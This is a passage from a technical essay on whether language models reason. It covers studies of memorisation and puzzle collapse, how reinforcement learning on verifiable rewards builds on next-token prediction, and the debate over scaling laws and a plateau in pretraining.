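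One explanation is that models had memorised the original questions or relied on patterns in how people write them. A lower score with new numbers doesn't prove memorisation if those numbers make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant clause tests something different, because it breaks the convention that almost every number in a school question matters. A model that predicts such text well would tend to use the clause's number. Giving the wrong total is still a failure of reasoning, because the facts in the question determine the answer.

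Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) removed these complications in *To See the Unseen* by using artificial logic problems, which might state "If A then B" and "A", then ask whether B is true. They trained ten-layer Transformers from scratch to write out the facts they could derive before answering. They kept 100 tokens out of the training problems and later used them as names for statements. The standard Transformer solved new problems with familiar tokens but failed when even one token was new, because it had learned never to write the unseen token. It left the token out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead.

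The gradient explains part of this. In training, an unseen token is always a wrong answer, so every update pushes its output vector away from the context vector. All unseen tokens get nearly the same push, while weight decay shrinks the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance D between two such vectors changes at each step according to

D(new) ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) · D(old)

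where η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the greatest length of the context vectors, and p is the highest probability that the model gives to either unseen token. Once the model has learned that these tokens don't occur, p is tiny and the distance shrinks. If η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and r²p = 0.0001, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.99991, so after 50,000 steps it is about 1 per cent of what it was. The model can then hardly tell the symbols apart. The proof is for ordinary gradient descent, but the researchers observed the same collapse with the optimiser that developers normally use.

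Two changes prevented the failure on unseen symbols without giving up next-token prediction. Adding an attention path that copied symbols directly from the input was enough for problems with one unseen symbol, if the training data contained enough different symbols, but it didn't help when all the symbols were new. Keeping the token vectors fixed at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, allowed models to handle entirely new symbols, if the training data was varied enough or the model had the copying path. The networks had therefore learned a procedure that didn't depend on particular symbols, but ordinary training had left them unable to tell new symbols apart or output them.

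This collapse probably doesn't explain the results of *GSM-Symbolic*, because a new name or number in a school problem consists of familiar tokens. It does occur in real models, but to a lesser extent. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the model with 1 billion weights, the reserved tokens' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. The smallest model took about 5,000 steps to learn logic problems written with the reserved tokens, but under 500 when the problems used letters or adjectives.

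Lin and colleagues found that training on every token of a problem helped a small model learn to reason, but Lazić and colleagues got worse results when they included the randomly generated questions in the loss. The benefit of predicting the question evidently depends on the task.

### Long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that requires combining the solutions of smaller problems. They reported that the models failed as the problems grew, whether they were only prompted or trained further, and even when they were trained on step-by-step solutions. They attributed many partly correct answers to the models' use of surface patterns.

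Multiplication has many such patterns. The last digit of 4,817 × 2,369 depends only on 7 × 9 = 63, so it must be 3, and rounding the two numbers gives a good estimate of the first digits. Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain to predict which patterns models would learn:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a digit of the answer, X is a part of the question, and H measures uncertainty. If X is the last digit of each factor and Y is the last digit of the product, the value is 1, because X determines Y. For a digit in the middle of the product, any single pair of digits gives a value close to zero. A model can therefore get the ends of the answer right without knowing how to multiply.

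Dziri and colleagues also proved that errors accumulate as a problem requires more operations. Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires n² single-digit products. Suppose each product is right 99 per cent of the time. Under the same doubtful assumptions, LeCun's formula gives a 91 per cent chance that all the products are right for three-digit numbers, 37 per cent for ten-digit numbers and 2 per cent for 20-digit numbers.

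Malach's small network learned multiplication through next-token prediction on fully worked examples, so the failures don't show that the method can't teach it. However, he tested the network only on four-digit numbers. A model that calls a calculator avoids the problem, but we can't tell from its answers whether the network has learned to multiply.

### The puzzle dispute

The sharpest public argument about long problems followed *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping two groups of checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river under certain restrictions. The researchers compared reasoning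 models with similar models that didn't write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that long reasoning delays the collapse but doesn't remove the limit behind it.

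The critics' reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of its writing. It argues that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. The Tower of Hanoi shows the difficulty well, because N disks require at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table assumes that a move takes ten tokens and that a model gets one move in 1,000 wrong:

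| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | practically zero |

By these figures, a model limited to 64,000 output tokens couldn't fit the answer to a 13-disk puzzle. Well before that point, a model that had learned the method would usually fail because of a single mistake. A collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the method.

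The critics also object that the test included impossible puzzles. The classic river crossing, for example, has no solution for six or more couples when the boat holds three people. A grading program that accepts only a valid list of moves will mark a model wrong even if it correctly reports that no solution exists. This is a serious flaw in any score that includes such puzzles, but it doesn't affect scores on the solvable ones.

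They recommend accepting other forms of solution, such as a program. The method for the Tower of Hanoi fits into one rule: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and put the others on top of it by the same method. A model that can run code could write this rule as a short program and have the computer generate the moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model might remember the program. Writing a program for an unfamiliar puzzle would be much better evidence of reasoning.

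The objection about output limits is weaker for puzzles with short solutions. Swapping two groups of ten checkers takes 120 moves, or about 1,200 tokens at the same rate, and a model with the same error rate would make no mistakes 89 per cent of the time. Neither a lack of space nor occasional errors could explain a score of zero at that size. The critics themselves point out that the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, since a short solution may take a lot of searching to find.

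Despite the collapse, the models may have had a general procedure that they couldn't carry out reliably. That wouldn't meet the working definition of general reasoning, which requires correct answers on larger problems. The theorems about a fixed number of layers don't explain the collapse, because the models could write out their steps.

### What has faded and what remains

Models' trouble with rare versions of familiar tasks has faded the most, although it was still measurable in o1-preview on harder examples. The preference for probable answers was weaker in that model but still substantial. The reversal gap is much smaller in large released models than in GPT-4, especially when they reason before answering, but it has hardly changed since 2023 in controlled experiments that train models on facts in only one direction.

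It is harder to tell whether the failures on multi-digit multiplication, altered school problems and the long puzzles have lasted. Current models do far better on difficult mathematics than the models in the original studies, but a high score on other problems doesn't settle the question. A proper retest of multiplication would exclude calculators and use numbers longer than those in training. For school problems, it would compare each question with new variants whose arithmetic is equally difficult, and for puzzles, it would use only solvable ones whose answers fit well within the output limit.

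Even if later models recovered completely, next-token prediction could still have caused the original failures. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, developers changed the data, the size of the models and the later training all at once, so we can't tell from better scores which change helped. Reinforcement learning may have taught a model to check its answers, or only to make better use of what it had already learned from text. A failure that persists after all this training might not come from the next-token loss either, as the preference for common phrases illustrates. Experiments that change one part of the training at a time are more informative. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, a model trained with next-token prediction scored close to zero or close to 100 per cent on the same reversals, depending on what it read before making its prediction.

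## How much of present reasoning comes from reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and usually gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the program checks the answer by running a set of tests. This method uses almost the same gradient as next-token prediction.

### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y to a given question, and r(y) the reward for it. The average reward J is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible answers. The gradient of π is π times the gradient of ln π, so

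∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y)

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the training program samples a few from the model and averages r(y) ∇ln π(y) over them. By the chain rule of probability, ln π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y. The update, called the policy gradient, is therefore the next-token update on the model's own output, multiplied by the reward. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues describe the procedure as guess-and-check in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2026).

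With rewards of 0 and 1, this simple version trains on the right answers as if they were ordinary text and ignores the wrong ones. A popular method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also learns from wrong answers. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the weight

(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes the wrong answers' tokens less probable.

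Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining mainly in that the model learns from its own output and is scored on whole answers. Learning from its own output, including its mistakes, makes training resemble the way people use the model. Each answer gets one score, even if it is several thousand tokens long, and the score applies equally to every token. A wrong step in a solution that ends in the right number is therefore reinforced as much as a correct one.

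The model also learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its answers are wrong, because each reward equals the average and the update is zero. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, this happens in 99 per cent of groups of eight. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create an ability or only select from those the model already has.

### Counting successes over many attempts

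To tell the two apart, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

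where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two right answers out of ten, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78.

A model can improve on one attempt and get worse on many. Suppose that a test has two problems and that training makes the model reliable on one but stops it from ever solving the other:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
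|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

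One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved on new problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems:

| Training steps | Same collection, pass@1 | Same collection, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
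| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The gains on the first attempt are much larger than the losses at 256 attempts, and most of the gains came early. By step 450, the model solved 42.5 per cent of its training problems on the first attempt but only 28.3 per cent of the new ones, so some of the later loss at 256 attempts may come from training too long on a small set. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, and three did so on the new problems. It is therefore safer to conclude that this training added little at 256 attempts than that it always lowers performance there.

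They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a fairly high average probability per token, and concluded that the base model already had these ways of reasoning. This is a weak test, because a few decisive tokens hardly affect an average. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each add only 0.023 nats to the average loss, but they make the whole answer ten billion times less probable than if each of those tokens had a probability of 1.

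### Lucky guesses

A model can also succeed in one of many attempts by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Guessing probably helps base models more than models trained with reinforcement learning, because base models' answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, they read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing any steps, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution in five of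 the six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. The programming results showed the same trend and are more convincing, because code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

Even careful readers can accept a flawed solution. Yue and colleagues print as correct a base model's solution to a problem about 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The model uses a sound method, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. In the same solution, the model starts again after getting an impossible negative result, a behavior that many people attribute to reinforcement learning.

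### The case for new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base version can do. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks finds solutions that the starting model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen without the model learning any new steps. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 and would most likely fail in all of 128 attempts. If training raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.7, the model solves the problem with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, or about once in six attempts.

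They tested this on four artificial systems of rules. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7 and the model adds movements forwards and backwards, so that "forward ad" plus "back ef" means 3 − 33 = −30, or "back ec". The others involved the rotors of a cipher machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. Reinforcement learning used only problems with a single operation, and the test problems had two to five. Before training, the models failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems in at least an eighth of attempts, and their average success rate on this 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

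Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows. A model with a success rate of 0.0024 would solve the problem about once in 400 attempts, so by a generous enough standard it could already solve it. The distinction matters more for longer problems. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.7 would complete 50 steps about twice in 100 million attempts, while one with a probability of 0.99 per step would succeed 61 per cent of the time. No practical amount of sampling could make up that difference, and the working definition of general reasoning requires success on larger problems. However, most of the models in this experiment had received instruction training beforehand, so their starting abilities did not come from pretraining alone.

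Training on better text can also take a model past its base model's limit. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long written solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained version did clearly better than the base model at every number of attempts, unlike a version trained with reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method selects problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for base models from three families, but the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone because the teacher's guidance was also part of the training.

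Training a model on a teacher's solutions is ordinary next-token prediction. The loss that people blame for the limits of base models can therefore also extend what those models can do, if the text contains the right steps. But DeepSeek-R1 learned to write such solutions largely through reinforcement learning, so a model trained to predict its solutions still benefits indirectly from reinforcement learning.

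### How reward makes rare solutions common

Tsilivis and colleagues analyzed a case in which next-token prediction teaches a model to solve a problem, but the model still answers no better than chance. The task is to compute the parity of 50 bits, which gradient descent can hardly learn from answers alone. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity is their product. A fraction p of the training texts are long and give the running product after every bit, and the rest give only the final answer.

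A small Transformer soon learned to write the long solutions correctly, but it had to guess when it wrote a short one. It wrote long solutions with probability p, as the next-token loss encourages it to. Its accuracy with ordinary sampling was therefore p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5 per cent when p = 0.25.

Always choosing the most probable token made things worse. The first running product is just the first bit. All long texts begin with it, and so do half of the short ones, because the parity equals the first bit half of the time. After writing the first bit, the model therefore continues with a probability of

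2p / (1 + p)

and stops with a probability of (1 − p) / (1 + p). For p = 0.25, these are 0.4 and 0.6, so the most probable choice is to stop, and the answer is right half of the time. Continuing is the more probable choice only if p is greater than 1/3. In the experiments, the switch from guessing to perfect accuracy also happened at around one third. With p = 0.25, the model still answered at chance level after about 13 million training sequences.

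Reward changes the proportions. Suppose that the model samples many answers and trains only on the correct ones. Long answers are always right and short ones half of the time, so the share of long answers among the correct ones is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. The share of long answers rises from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24 and 39 per cent over six rounds, after which the model's most probable answer is long and correct. The average answer becomes longer only because longer answers are right more often.

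Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works with a practical amount of training, unless long solutions become exponentially rare as the number of bits grows. The proof covers a simple linear predictor, like the one Malach studied, that is rewarded only for answers with a correct chain. In their experiments, Transformers mostly also succeeded when the reward depended only on the final answer. In similar experiments on multiplying two five-digit numbers, accuracy could jump from about zero to 100 per cent after the switch to reinforcement learning.

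In this account, the model learns the whole procedure from next-token prediction and learns to use it from reward. If the model were scored on one attempt per problem, all of the improvement would still appear to come from reinforcement learning. This result assumes that correct solutions were already in the training text, so the theory is a poor guide to problems whose solutions nobody has written out. A test with Llama 3.2 suggests that real models can go further than the theory describes. The model was trained on school mathematics solutions, only 5 per cent of which included the working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched, and then exceeded, the accuracy of a model trained on full solutions. Its later answers no longer resembled the training solutions, and the researchers suspect that it was drawing on its earlier pretraining.

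### Why easy problems matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reward can teach a procedure the model has never seen in full. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains of n nodes each and names a starting node. The model moves from node to node until it reaches the end of a chain, and gets a reward only if that chain contains the starting node. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for every n without writing intermediate steps.

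The model starts with a slight preference for following edges forwards, which stands in for what pretraining might have taught it. It also sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it jumps in 10 per cent of its steps, it has a 73 per cent chance of taking three steps without a jump, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of taking 50. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain. So on a problem that starts far from the end, getting slightly better at each step hardly changes the reward, much as finding two of the three positions in a parity problem doesn't help.

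Near the end of a chain, a better step brings reward immediately. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, a one-layer Transformer learns to step forwards almost every time. The training time grows only as n², and the procedure works from any starting node. If all problems start at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after training time exponential in n. A model that wandered back and forth before reaching the right end would also receive the reward, but training favours the direct route.

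The proof assumes an attention layer without softmax, exact average gradients, and a second weight matrix that never changes. It also excludes problems of intermediate difficulty, probably for technical reasons. In small experiments, the effect persisted without most of these restrictions. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find the value of a variable from a system of equations, rewarding only the final answer and the format. They tested it on the hardest problems, at level 15:

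| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| only level 15 | 52.9% |
| levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked far better than training on the problems in the test, and the model solved problems five levels harder than any it had trained on. Training on only very easy problems did not work. This fits Frydenlund's experiments, in which models could learn the path-star task once the data contained smaller versions of it. Reinforcement learning and next-token prediction both need these easier examples, because both follow a gradient and can learn only when partial progress raises the reward or lowers the loss.

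### Reasoning from base models without further training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more probable, a better way of sampling should achieve something similar with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing answers in proportion to

p(y)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is greater than 1. This makes answers that were already probable more so.

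Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, whereas the new method takes account of the complete solutions each token can lead to. Suppose a solution can begin with A, which leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, or with B, which leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, the new method gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is more likely. A lower temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36, so B is more likely.

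Calculating these weights for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and chooses between the two versions by comparing their probabilities. It does this repeatedly before writing the next part. No step requires training or a program that checks whether the answer is right.

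They report that this nearly matches GRPO on MATH500 and can beat it on programming tasks, which the GRPO model's reinforcement learning did not cover. Later work has made the method much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than ten times, and *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached 75.8 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewriting mainly where the model is least certain.

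The sampling method helps much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, with no fine-tuning first, and compared the result with the base model. On MATH500, the sampling method raised the base model's score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while the trained version scored 84.4. On AIME, the sampling method was no better than always choosing the most probable token, and the share of answers that never reached a conclusion nearly doubled. Sharpening can only favour text that is already probable under the model, and the right solution to a hard problem may not be the most probable text.

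Zhang and colleagues then measured how many of the trained model's decisions the base model needs. At each position, they compared the two models' most probable tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise the base model wrote the next one. The table gives the results on 120 AIME problems:

| Method | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
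| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, yet this recovered 90 per cent of the trained model's advantage over the base model. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a successful solution, including most of the individual calculations. But 4 per cent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and the trained model chose them after processing the problem and everything written so far. These choices may include the hardest parts of the reasoning. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect.

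Base model scores are the most direct evidence about next-token prediction by itself. A base model with 4 billion weights solves 71 per cent of MATH500 problems on its first attempt, so reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of the final score on that benchmark. On AIME, it accounts for about half. These proportions depend on the model. Qwen2.5-7B started at 34.5 per cent on MATH500 and more than doubled its score after reinforcement learning. Some of the gain also has little to do with reasoning, because reinforcement learning teaches models to follow the requested format and state an answer, which base models often fail to do.

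It is harder to say what kind of text these abilities came from because, as with most open models, outsiders can't check how many worked solutions the Qwen base models trained on. The effect of "Alright" is a clue. Zhang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that describes the word as a cue from Qwen3's training data. The base model had apparently learned to continue such an opening with careful reasoning, but when it generated its own first word, it often started calculating straight away.

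## Does the record point to a plateau or to further gains?

Developers can predict fairly well how much a base model's loss will fall with more weights and text, but they are far worse at predicting what the model will be able to do. Much of the argument about a plateau comes from that difference.

### A formula for the loss

When researchers train many models of different sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve. They call a formula for such a curve a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted one to over 400 Transformers, the largest with 16 billion weights:

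L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E estimates the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

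Chinchilla, the model that Delétang and colleagues later used as a compressor, has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the loss the formula gives for Chinchilla and for models with 10 and 100 times as much of both:

| Weights | Tokens | Extra loss from limited weights | Extra loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
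| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so each row takes 100 times as much computation as the row above it. The loss falls by 0.12 nats from the first row to the second and by only 0.06 from the second to the third. Under this formula, the loss keeps falling toward 1.69, but each further reduction of the same size takes more computation. Adding weights alone can't bring the loss down to 1.69, because with 1.4 trillion tokens of text, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of 1.85.

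Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their results that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

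Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute. To lower the cost of running a model, developers train a smaller one on more tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained on about 180 tokens per weight.

The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing model size and text by about 3.2 times each. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to three causes: the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the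 start of training, and optimiser settings that have to change with model size.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then found a mistake in the fit itself. They recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the same formula. They estimated a loss floor of 1.82, compared with Hoffmann's 1.69. Hoffmann's program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. Hoffmann's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the predicted loss from limited text by about 13 per cent for a typical run.

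With the new constants, the predicted loss falls from 1.97 to 1.89 when Chinchilla's weights and tokens both increase tenfold. The new floor is slightly higher than the 1.81 that the old constants predict for the larger model, even though both sets of constants were fitted to the same experiments. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of Hoffmann's methods, and the subtitle of *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) refers to the Rashomon effect, in which quite different formulas fit the same data about equally well. A fitted floor therefore doesn't show that models have nearly run out of things to learn.

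### From loss to ability

If a model's loss on a 1,000-token text falls by 0.12 nats per token, the model assigns that text about 10⁵² times as much probability. But tokens that require reasoning are so rare that the model's reasoning could have improved greatly or not at all.

Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the method of scoring produces many of the jumps. Suppose that a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right, and that errors in different digits are independent:

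| Chance of getting each digit right | Average loss if every digit has this probability | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

Steady gains in the number of correct digits would look like a long plateau and then a sudden leap to someone who scored only whole answers.

This explains how a jump can arise without any sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters, because a number with one wrong digit is a wrong answer and a proof with one false step is invalid. Both sides can be right about the same model. For example, the network that learned addition modulo 113 built its method gradually, long before its accuracy jumped.

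Predicting new abilities is harder, because counting correct digits helps only if researchers already know which ability to expect and how to measure partial success at it. Multiple-choice scores are a further difficulty because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while that of a wrong option rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the model now gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before.

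### The case for a plateau

In the best-known forecast, Ilya Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but text does not, because "we have but one internet". A month later, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and reported that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

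The limit on public text still appears to be some way off. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. By Hoffmann's formula, training on that much text instead of an unlimited supply adds only 0.036 nats to the loss. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on all of it would have 15 trillion weights and take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

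By this rough count, the amount of text wasn't yet the main obstacle. But the formula counts all tokens as equally useful. In Ruis and colleagues' study, demonstrations of methods mattered most for reasoning, and these may run out long before text in general does.

The amount of computation that training requires is another argument for a plateau. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed the decline to reinforcement learning on a smaller model having become a better use of limited computing power, and it expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, so the drop may not signal a retreat from scaling.

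A 12-person panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence combined the two arguments in November 2026. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the largest models costs too much. It still expected further advances, from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

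Other sceptics make claims that the scaling curve can't settle. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which nobody can check yet. In September 2026, Yann LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to artificial general intelligence. LeCun and Marcus could both be right even if benchmark scores kept rising for years, because models can improve without approaching human-level or general intelligence.

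### The case for continued gains

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can use it for models too far apart in ability to compare on a single benchmark. Epoch AI's tables give 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Small differences in score mean little, since Epoch's error range for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

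Individual tests show steeper rises. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch issued a corrected and slightly smaller set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made that share of Tier 4 unsolvable, a model could still have scored 58 per cent on the original set, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

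ARC-AGI-3 takes a different approach, with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when it appeared in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard harness. (A harness is the program around a model that passes it each new situation and manages what it can still read of the past.)

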